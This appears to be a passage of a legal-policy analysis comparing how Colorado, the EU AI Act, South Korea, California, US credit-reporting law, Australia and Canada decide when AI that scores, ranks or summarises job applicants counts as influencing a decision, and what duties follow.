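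The choice of standard matters even more when there are several outputs. The legislators wrote "an ADMT output", in the singular, so a lawyer can test each score separately. Take the employer that weights five AI scores at 16% each and an interviewer's rating at 20%. Under the broader standard, this causes little difficulty because 16% is not trifling. Under the narrower one, the employer can argue that each score is de minimis beside the other 84%. The applicant can answer that 64 of those 84 percentage points also come from AI. If only the interviewer's rating counts as independent, the comparison is 20% against 16%, which is hardly a significantly larger role. The applicant's argument is better, because otherwise an employer could make every score negligible by adding more AI scores.

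### Who has to prove it

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Under the rules, material influence is presumed if the technology produces output such as a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption only with evidence.

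In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores. She can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review, but she can't if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

The rules accept evidence that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
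- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out that review;
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Crenshaw objected to an earlier version, in which the presumption required the decision to be consistent with the output. He argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time. Agreement does prove little, but it makes sense to ask the employer to explain it, because the employer has the files and logs and the attorney general doesn't. The adopted wording that Staney quotes appears to drop the consistency requirement. This removes the test Crenshaw criticized, but he may not like the result, because seeing the score is now enough to trigger the presumption, and disagreement with the score is now evidence for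 the employer.

The rules are weaker on rebuttal evidence, which shows that the manager could have decided independently, not that she did. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' CV-screening experiment could also have decided independently, but most followed the software. An employer could produce good evidence on every item except disagreement even if its software determined most of the results.

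The rules therefore bring Colorado closer to California than the act's wording suggests. In both states, an employer can avoid the duties by arranging a proper human review before the decision. The main difference is that Colorado presumes against the employer, which must justify its claim that the duties don't apply. This presumption helps the applicant, although only the attorney general can use it.

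### Tools that only summarise or draft

The legislators excluded summaries in two places, with different wording. The definition of ADMT excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The definition of a consequential decision excludes the use of ADMT to summarise, organise or present information for human review, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the result.

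The exclusion in the definition of ADMT is more useful to an employer, so the employer's lawyer will try it first. It covers more tasks, including drafting, and has no express condition about influence. In its August notice, the Department of Law took the position that a tool under this exclusion has no "ADMT output", so nothing it produces can materially influence a decision.

The word "solely" limits the provision. A tool that summarises a CV and adds "recommended for interview" does more than summarise, so it falls outside. The phrase "administrative processing" may limit the provision further, because judging an applicant's merits is not obviously administrative. But a court might give the phrase little weight because it is so awkward.

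Much then depends on what counts as an inference, which the August notice defined as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the technology reaches. "Eight years in sales, two as a manager" is a summary, but "Experienced salesperson with limited leadership" contains two characterisations, and language models often write phrases like the second. An employer that wants the exclusion would have to configure the software to report only facts, and then check that it does.

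Even a purely factual summary can influence the reader by what it leaves out. If the software mentions a two-year gap in employment but omits the applicant's explanation that she was caring for a parent, she may lose the interview because of the omission, even though the software drew no inference.

General chatbots have a separate exclusion if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way. The working group's draft required that the technology not be "intended" for such decisions, and legislators added "by a person" to the enacted text. A recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot and asks whom to interview intends that use, so her employer can't rely on the chatbot company's terms.

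### Whether summaries change what readers decide

The hiring experiments described earlier tested recommendations, which the two exclusions for summaries are not meant to cover. Research suggests that summaries can also affect decisions. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The summaries tended to sound more favourable than the reviews.

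A gap of 32 percentage points is large, but the sample was small and the participants made hypothetical decisions about cheap products. A recruiter may be more careful and can also open the CV, although employers buy summaries so that recruiters won't need to.

Summaries can also describe groups differently. In a 2025 study of adult social care, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics had language models summarise the records of 617 people twice, changing only the person's gender. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, which could make women's needs look less serious. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such pattern. Rickman didn't test what social workers did with the summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the differences would affect the care people received.

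Neither study involved recruiters, and I would not use either to estimate how many applicants lose out. But they do cast doubt on an exclusion that depends on whether the summary contains an inference. A better test would be whether the reader also looked at the original. However neutral the summary's wording, a recruiter can't notice what it leaves out without also reading the CV.

### What follows a refusal

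If the employer can't rebut the presumption, it must send a rejected applicant an explanation within thirty days. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules required specific reasons, so citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. The employer also had to disclose any score that was a principal reason for the refusal. Being unable to explain how the technology influenced the decision would itself be a breach. This gives employers a strong incentive not to buy software whose results they can't explain.

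The applicant may then ask for *meaningful human review*. Under the act, the reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and inputs, and the main factors behind it.

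Crenshaw described the act as requiring "only" a trained person with the authority to override, which leaves out most of this list. The condition against defaulting to the output is unusual because it covers how the reviewer decides as well as what she can do. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review under the adopted rules. The employer has to offer a review only where that is commercially reasonable, and has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review.

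An employer with 999 rejected applicants will often argue that reviewing them all isn't practical. Reviewing even 100 of them for half an hour each would take 50 hours.

It is uncertain when any of this will matter in practice. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Mills (2026) recounts in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026. A court order in that case has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Business groups want more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months. In reply to such requests, the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind it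 later. Employers normally get 60 days to correct a violation that the attorney general considers curable.

### The five hiring steps in Colorado

Software that turns CVs into structured fields will usually fall outside the act, which excludes narrow data-processing functions that neither draw an inference about a person nor materially influence the decision. The working group's draft also required the function to avoid "contributing to" a decision. Almost no CV software could have met that requirement, so the enacted wording is much more favorable to employers. The exclusion doesn't apply if the software labels people "junior" or "senior", because that is an inference. Even when the exclusion applies, an applicant whose dates the software misread can ask to correct them if the error causes the filter to reject her, because the act covers the filter.

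The filter is the easiest step to classify because it alone determined the result for the 400 people it removed. The act covers technology that "uses computation" to generate an output, whether or not it has discretion, although Crenshaw proposes exempting pre-set cut-offs because such tools have none. The interim draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as rebuttal evidence. That is reasonable where a manager rejects someone for lacking a required licence and the AI score did not affect the decision. It makes no sense where the software applies the cut-off, because the cut-off is then how the software influenced the result. In one of the department's August examples, software found an applicant's income too high for a housing grant, and the organisation had to explain this even though an employee had reviewed the decision.

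The ranking materially influences the rejection of the 550 people whose files the recruiter never opens. Another August example supports this. Software chose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the department treated the other 77 as having suffered an adverse outcome. For the 50 people whose files the recruiter opens, the presumption applies because she saw their ranks, but the employer may be able to rebut it with the log of opened files and her notes. Even if it does, the employer must post the advance notice, because the ranking's influence on the other 550 makes it covered technology.

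The employer should read a sample of the software's summaries. Summaries that contain only facts from the CVs are probably excluded, even if the recruiter reads nothing else. If they contain phrases such as "strong fit", the exclusions probably don't apply, and the employer needs evidence that the recruiter relied on the CVs.

The drafting exclusion doesn't cover the draft recommendation, because it proposes whom to hire. The exclusion would apply if the employer had the manager decide first and the software then write up her reasons, provided that she didn't revise the decision after reading the text. Currently, she reads the recommendation before she signs, so the presumption applies to every finalist. She disagreed with the recommendation in one of 50 cases, which helps the employer only for that finalist. For the other 49, the employer needs evidence of her own review, such as her interview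 notes.

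## Lists of high-risk uses and their exemptions

A company that sells CV-ranking software in the EU must work out, before any recruiter uses the product, whether the AI Act's main duties apply. It can't yet ask whether a score affected someone's rejection, as a Colorado employer must. EU legislators therefore reversed the usual order and put intended use first. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use. Its contribution to a decision matters mainly afterwards, if the provider claims an exemption.

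### What is on the list

The list, Annex III of the act, has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. (Safety components of products such as medical devices are high-risk under a separate rule, to which the exemptions below do not apply.)

Only the uses named within each area count as high-risk. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't cover software that prices car insurance, even when the customer can't get to work without a car. The European Commission can add or remove uses, but until it does, a provider can't add or remove a system by arguing about how much harm it might do.

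The AI Act's employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers targeted job adverts, which California and Colorado exclude. People who never see an advert are hard to notify, but this matters less under the AI Act because most of its duties concern the system itself. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 exclude adverts placed only according to a website's content, since anyone who visits the site can see them.

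### Intended purpose

A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. How customers use the system doesn't matter at this stage. A ranking tool sold for recruitment is high-risk even if nobody has bought it yet. If one buyer sorts CVs with a tool sold for sorting customer emails, the tool does not become high-risk for its maker.

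General-purpose tools fit this definition badly, because a company that sells a chatbot for any office task may never have thought about recruitment. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose if the company presents the chatbot as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the banned use. For example, a company that prohibits screening job applicants could not rely on that ban if it advertised the chatbot with a story about a recruiter who used it to halve her shortlisting time.

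The Commission's position on contradictory marketing is well supported, since the act's definition of intended purpose includes sales materials. Its position on silence is harder to defend, because the act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose. A provider could object that the Commission treats uses the provider could merely foresee as uses it intended. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, but until then a provider can avoid the dispute by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials.

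Such an exclusion can shift the duties to the customer. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot whose maker has ruled out recruitment, her employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. The employer would then have to produce technical documentation for software it did not build. The original provider normally has to help, but under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it does not have to if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

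### Why a human decision-maker does not change the class

The Commission states in the draft that an employer's software does not leave the high-risk class just because a manager always makes the final decision, since a person's involvement does not change what the software is for.

The act's structure supports the Commission's view that human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If it also exempted them, a provider could escape all the other requirements, including those on accuracy and data, by meeting this one. A person's role can still help a provider claim an exemption, for instance if the provider shows that the person finished her own assessment before the software ran.

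### The four exemptions

A provider can exempt a listed system if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its draft shows what it would accept and reject under each:

| Condition | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the material that a person will assess |
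| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a decision and providing a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with past practice, for quality control | Looking for deviations in hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
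| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending how to decide the case |

Whether a tool for procedural tasks is exempt depends largely on whether a person or the software supplied the substance. The Commission would exempt a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen, but not one that chooses the qualifications itself. This distinction is sensible because an unnecessary demand for a master's degree can exclude many suitable people before anyone applies.

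The Commission also thinks that software should not be exempt if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for a human assessment, even though the official can still read everything. In a visa application with forty attachments, an official can check at a glance whether software has correctly filed a document under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". But software that marks a letter from the applicant's employer "less useful" assesses how much the letter matters to the case, which is part of the official's job, and an official who is short of time may never open it. The Commission would exempt visa software that only scans and files documents without removing any, but not software that hides documents or suggests next steps.

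Exempt tasks can still cause harm. The draft also exempts software that flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them, although an applicant may lose weeks if the software is wrong.

The condition on improving human work requires a person to have already finished an activity and reached a result. The software may refine that result but should not change anyone's rights or economic position. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies if an official reverses her refusal after seeing a contradiction that the software flagged. It should, because the software was not intended to propose a different result, and it would be perverse for a checking tool to lose the exemption because it found a real mistake.

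Tools that detect patterns may have more influence. They can lead someone to replace an earlier assessment, but only if a person properly reviews the case first. The software must flag and explain any discrepancy, and may not derive criteria from old decisions and propose a new assessment. These limits matter because past practice can be a bad standard. If recruiters have long rejected women for a job, the first recruiter to hire a woman will stand out as a deviation.

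Preparatory tasks, such as indexing and searching, must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can take place during it. The software can give the official general information to consider, but not an evaluation of the particular case.

### Profiling always defeats the exemption

A listed system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. AI systems always involve automated processing, so the provider only has to consider whether its system uses personal data to evaluate someone.

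According to the Commission, evaluation must include some prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age is therefore not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict how long they will stay in a job would be. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number is not profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

Profiling rules out the exemption even if the person profiled is not the person the decision is about. In the rejected example on hiring patterns, the software profiles the recruiters. The Commission would accept a similar tool that uses anonymised data to look for bias in past hiring decisions and does not evaluate identifiable people.

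The profiling rule limits the exemptions in recruitment mostly to tools that don't evaluate applicants, such as those that schedule interviews or acknowledge applications. Software that evaluates a candidate nearly always has to process personal data and assess something about her, such as her ability or reliability. The provider of a scoring tool can usually rule out an exemption because the tool profiles candidates, without considering how much weight recruiters give the score.

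### Whether "material influence" is a separate test

Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It then sets out the four conditions. A provider that meets one of them needs to know whether it must also show that its system does not materially influence the outcome.

Three paragraphs of the draft guidelines bear on this:

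- Paragraph 85 explains that a system that meets a condition "typically" does not materially influence the outcome.
- Paragraph 88 rules out any "separate or independent assessment" of risk besides the conditions, even though some risks may remain. But it also tells providers to interpret the conditions in the light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision.
- Paragraph 105 requires a preparatory task to have a "very low" possible impact on the assessment. It adds that a system without material influence has no impact on the substance of a decision, "and thereby the outcome".

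The word "typically" implies that some systems meet a condition and still have material influence. The first part of paragraph 88 would exempt these systems, but the last part suggests that their providers have interpreted the condition too broadly.

In one of the Commission's examples, a law firm uses software to check applicants' bar membership numbers against an official register, and the software returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". If the job requires admission to the bar, that answer can end an application. The Commission nevertheless exempts the software as performing a narrow procedural task, because it only confirms a fact and staff follow up any problems.

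Material influence therefore works better as a guide to interpreting the four conditions than as a fifth condition. The act's wording supports this, because the exemption applies where "any" of the four is met. A provider with a clear case need not prove anything more. In a doubtful case, such as software that decides which documents appear at the top of a file, its likely influence on the reader should count against the exemption. For preparatory tasks the two readings lead to nearly the same result, because paragraph 105 makes low impact part of what "preparatory" means. (Where several systems work together, the Commission does use material influence as a test in its own right.)

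Colorado's act uses similar words, but there material influence brings technology within the law. In the EU, the provider of a listed system has to justify treating the system as not high-risk.

The draft also considers influence earlier than the act's structure suggests, when determining whether a system is on the list. According to the Commission, software "evaluates" candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, while a tool that only displays an unaltered employment history may not be on the list. Yet the Commission treats software that only converts the format of applications as listed but exempt. A provider must register an exempt system but has no obligations for an unlisted one. The final guidelines should settle whether purely factual tools are exempt or unlisted.

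### Self-assessment and registration

The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must document the intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not involve profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

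In September 2023, while the act was still under negotiation, more than a hundred civil society organisations asked legislators to remove the exemptions, because a provider has a financial interest in finding that the rules don't apply to it. Registration partly addresses this objection by showing authorities which providers have claimed an exemption.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration of exempt systems. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in a joint opinion, and legislators kept the requirement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but no longer requires providers to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available.

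Deleting the summary is a mistake. Outsiders can still learn which condition a provider relies on, but they learn very little from seeing "preparatory task" beside the name of a CV tool. They need the reasons to recognise a bad claim, and now only the authorities can request the full assessment. The deletion also spares providers little work, because they must write the assessment anyway. By comparison, the US federal rules on high-impact AI require agencies to publish a summary of their reasons.

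### Delays to the rules and the guidelines

Companies complained mainly about cost, complexity and timing. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI company Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Legislators gave them much of what they wanted, and the rules for listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that from the same date some deployers will have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

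One official reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which are meant to help providers show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

The delay also matters for products already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company with a CV-ranking tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027. It is unclear how long the exemption would last, since companies often update such software and an update may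 count as a significant change.

The classification guidelines are also late. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline and released a draft in May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It then extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). No final version appears to have been published by early December, so providers are still planning from the draft.

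### South Korea's list

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a list. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport and public services, as well as evaluations with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. A business must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact and can ask the science ministry for confirmation. If it is, the business has duties such as managing risks, explaining results and providing human supervision.

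Human intervention seems to affect classification much more there than in the EU. When the act took effect, the ministry indicated that AI would generally not count as high-impact if a person makes the final decision. Officials reportedly named highly automated driving, in which no human needs to take over, as about the only current example of high-impact AI.

On that approach, a Korean employer whose manager signs every hiring decision would probably stay outside the high-impact rules, even though hiring is on the list. This has the same weakness as a literal reading of "solely" in the GDPR. It also makes human supervision both a duty for high-impact systems and a way to avoid that classification, a result the European Commission's approach prevents. South Korea's approach spares businesses from heavy duties for tools that people use with care, but the ministry would have to examine how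 people use them.

### The hiring workflow under the list

Software that turns CVs into structured fields is on the high-risk list but probably exempt. The Commission's draft gives a nearly identical example, a tool that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The result is the same because either ground is enough for an exemption. Adding labels such as "senior" would defeat the exemption, as in Colorado, but here the reason is that the labels are profiling. The exemption may also fail if the tool is part of a larger system that ranks applicants.

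The filter is high-risk because the act names filtering applications as a high-risk use, and judging which past jobs are similar is very likely profiling. Software that only compares a number of years with a fixed minimum may not be an AI system under the act, in which case the list doesn't apply.

The ranking is high-risk for the same reasons. It makes no difference whether the recruiter opens 50 of the 600 files or all of them, so the provider doesn't need the logs that matter under the GDPR and in Colorado. In one of the Commission's examples, the system is high-risk even though recruiters can review and override its rankings.

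Summaries are the most difficult step to classify. Software that calls someone a "strong fit" is very likely profiling. A factual summary looks more like preparation, but leaving out a job is much like marking it "less useful". The Commission would not let visa software hide documents from an official, and a recruiter who reads only the summary is in a similar position to that official. A cautious provider would therefore treat software that shortens CVs as high-risk, and claim the exemption only if it rearranges a CV without omitting anything.

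The draft recommendation after the interview is high-risk because it evaluates a particular candidate, even though the manager signs it. As in Colorado, the tool might not be high-risk if it worked only after the manager had decided. It could then correct the grammar of her written reasons or point out that she had confused two candidates, but it could not suggest hiring someone else.

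## Rules that apply when AI merely assists a decision

Software that only summarises CVs may fall outside Colorado's act, and its maker may be able to claim an exemption in the EU. Four other rules set lower thresholds. Three require only that software, or a report on the person, played some part in the decision. The fourth, Australia's, requires a close connection between the software and the decision.

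| Rule | Part played in the decision | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | "Assists or replaces" human judgement | Federal departments | Publish an impact assessment, with further duties at higher impact levels |
| California's employment regulations | "Facilitates" human decision-making | Employers with five or more employees | Avoid discrimination and keep records for four years |
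| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A refusal rests "in whole or in part" on a consumer report | Anyone who uses such a report | Tell the person |
| Australia's privacy disclosure duty | Does a thing "substantially and directly related to" making a decision | Federal agencies, businesses with turnover above A$3 million and some others | Describe the practice in a privacy policy |

### The case for a low threshold

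Under most of the tests described so far, an organisation benefits from describing its software's role as small. A New York employer can say that the interview counts for more than the score, and a Californian business can avoid the state's privacy rules on automated decisions by appointing a competent reviewer. But where a rule covers software that merely assists a decision, a manager who says she used the score "only as guidance" has conceded that the rule applies. An inspector can usually tell whether it applies from the software and the office procedure, without working out what the manager was thinking.

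Canada's rule is the clearest example. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal government policy, defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The directive covers software that makes one decision in a series or gives the officer a score, recommendation or summary.

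Even this threshold excludes some tools. Canada excludes software that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, because that task is clerical, and Colorado similarly excludes clerical uses. Canada also excludes software that applies a minimum age of 18 set by regulation, because there is no judgement left for it to replace. But it covers software that applies a simple rule if officials devised the rule from their own experience and discretion. Canada would therefore cover many of the pre-set cut-offs that Crenshaw wants Colorado to exempt. That seems right, since somebody used judgement to choose the cut-off and the software now applies it to everyone.

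California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, use similarly broad wording. They cover a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as a job or promotion. Their examples include searching CVs for particular terms and directing job adverts at particular groups. They exclude spreadsheets, databases and similar tools, as long as they don't make such a decision.

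The regulations apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to these systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They do not give applicants a right to a notice or an opt-out. If an applicant sues, evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant. An employer gains little by arguing that its software did not "facilitate" a decision, because discrimination would be unlawful anyway. If a recruiter reads every file carefully, the employer may fall outside the privacy regulations, but the employment regulations still apply.

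### How much is "in part"

The Fair Credit Reporting Act dates from 1970, long before employers scored applicants with AI. It regulates *consumer reports*, which companies such as credit bureaus and background-check firms compile about people for others to use. If a business takes an adverse action "based in whole or in part" on information in such a report, it must notify the person. An employer must also provide a copy of the report before it refuses someone a job, so that the applicant can point out errors, such as a criminal record that belongs to somebody else with the same name.

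In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court raised what seems to be the lowest threshold, "in part". The insurer GEICO had offered an applicant for car insurance a higher price than he would have received with an excellent credit score, but the same price as if it had ignored his score. The court held that GEICO owed him no notice, because "based on" required the credit report to be a necessary condition of the higher price.

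This strict reading, which also causes trouble under Colorado's act, lets an employer argue that it would have rejected the applicant anyway because of a poor interview. But sending a notice costs less than defending that argument, so a cautious employer will notify everyone whose report contained something unfavourable.

Whether the act applies depends mainly on where the information comes from. An employer's own software does not produce a consumer report when it reads a CV that the applicant sent in, but an outside company that gathers information about applicants and sells scores to employers may well produce one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in October 2024 treating some hiring scores as consumer reports, but withdrew it in May 2025.

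### Closeness to the decision in Australia

Australia's new duty begins on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to" making one. The duty applies only if the program uses personal information about an individual and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that individual's rights or interests.

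The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, explained both terms in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). Drawing on the government's memorandum to the bill, it treats "substantially" as meaning that the program's work is a key factor in the human's decision, and "directly" as meaning that this work has a direct connection with making the decision.

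An Excel formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline meets both parts of the test if the score is a key factor when a worker decides whom to attend to first. A formula that calculates a person's age from a date of birth may be directly related to a decision, but it is not substantially related. A tool can also be substantially but not directly related to a decision. If scheduling software gives a candidate the last interview on a Friday, when the manager is tired, that slot might keep her from getting the job, but the software did nothing connected with assessing her.

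The Australian test is therefore harder to meet than "assists". It uses the phrase "key factor", which California's privacy agency included in its first draft and later dropped. OAIC also pointed to case law on a different statute, in which "substantial" means real and not merely nominal. That standard would be much easier to meet. *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), by the law firm Allens, was written before the final guidance and listed the threshold for "substantially and directly" among the open questions.

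The regulator released its final guidance on 30 September, according to OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that a manager's approval does not by itself exempt a program from the disclosure duty. If AI assesses employees and recommends their bonuses, the employer may have to disclose this even if a manager approves the amounts. Whether it must depends on how far the manager relies on the output, whether she can override it and how closely the program fits into the process. Employers can argue about nearly the same facts in New York or Colorado.

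The Australian duty handles job adverts better than the American laws that exclude them. In one of OAIC's fictional cases, a job site shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, and a female graduate never sees it. OAIC asked the public whether this should count as a decision about her. If it does, the employer could meet the duty by describing its targeting in a public privacy policy, without knowing who she is.

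### Notices for everything, and duties that do little

Business groups object that low thresholds cover too much. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* reports that the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry called the definition of "computer program" too expansive. A fair reply is that the closeness test narrows the duty, as the age formula shows, but that test brings back the dispute about influence that a low threshold was supposed to avoid.

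A more serious objection is that legislators make a broad rule tolerable by requiring very little. Australian organisations must disclose what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of decisions the programs make or substantially assist. They do not have to notify individuals, explain a particular refusal or offer human review. The OAIC describes this duty as less onerous than a Western Australian law. Since July 2026, that law has required bodies regulated by the state to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the technology, and allow requests for human intervention.

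The OAIC's research found that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when their personal information is used in an automated decision that could affect them. A line in a privacy policy gives them only part of that information. A rejected applicant can learn from it that the employer uses software to shortlist people, but not how the software ranked her.

Even light publication duties can fail to inform the public. In October 2025, OAIC looked at 23 federal agencies whose governing laws authorise them to automate decisions (*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*). Of these, 17% disclosed under an existing publication scheme that they did so. Another 9% had not disclosed it but were likely to be doing it, judging by outside sources. For the remaining 74%, OAIC could not tell. These figures aren't a rate of non-compliance, because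 an agency may have authority to automate without using it, but they do show that a member of the public could seldom find out whether an agency automated decisions.

### How Canada scales the duties

Defenders of low thresholds can answer that a rule may cover many tools and still demand little of the harmless ones. Canada tries this with a questionnaire that a department must complete for each system, and whose results it must publish before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

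| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. As the directive stood in April 2024, the main duties increased as follows:

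| Level | Score | Notice to the public | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Plain-language notice | Required | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | Notice and published details of the system | Required | Human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Notice and published details of the system | Required, with more experts | Human | Treasury Board |

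At Level I, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must give an individual explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit.

The duties increase with a system's total score, and the stakes are only one component of that score. A system that scores the maximum for both impact and type of decision gets 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. It needs roughly 26 more points from the other areas before the directive requires a human to make the final decision. Most systems with serious effects will get some of those points because they use personal data. Still, the questions about data can add more to the score than the questions about harm.

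The deduction can also remove the duty to notify the public, though safeguards that make a system more trustworthy are a poor reason not to tell people about it. A system with 45 risk points scores 27%, which requires a public notice. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to 23% and the notice is no longer required.

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This instruction is harder to defend, because a department that has never investigated how its system affects disabled applicants could get a lower score than one that investigated and found a problem. An unknown answer should count as high risk until somebody has checked.

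### Canada's record

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a machine-learning system for employment insurance that shows how little the directive may require for a covered system. The system scored 30 points, about 18% of the present maximum, which put it at Level I, so the directive required no notice and no expert review. One safeguard the department mentioned is that officers recalculate a file if the client enquires about it. But a client who doesn't know that software handled the file has less reason to enquire.

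The low score may be justified. The assessment at least lets outsiders see and challenge the department's answers, which nobody could do with the New York employers that privately decided they were exempt. The dispute is now over how many points the system deserves rather than whether the rule applies, though the department still scores itself.

Departments have published few assessments to challenge. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, nearly all of them federal. The government had published only about 20 assessments at the time. Some of that gap may be lawful, because the directive excludes research tools, systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly, and some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. But nobody outside government can tell how much, because there is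 no public list of the systems that departments consider exempt.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also listed scope, periodic review, explanations, expert review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems. It recommended that departments publish assessments before launching a system, which the directive now requires.

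Canada's experience supports the low threshold more than the scoring. Departments can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer, but a missing assessment can go unnoticed, and a low score removes most of the duties. A simple notice at every level would correct part of this and add little work for departments, since they already have to write a public assessment.

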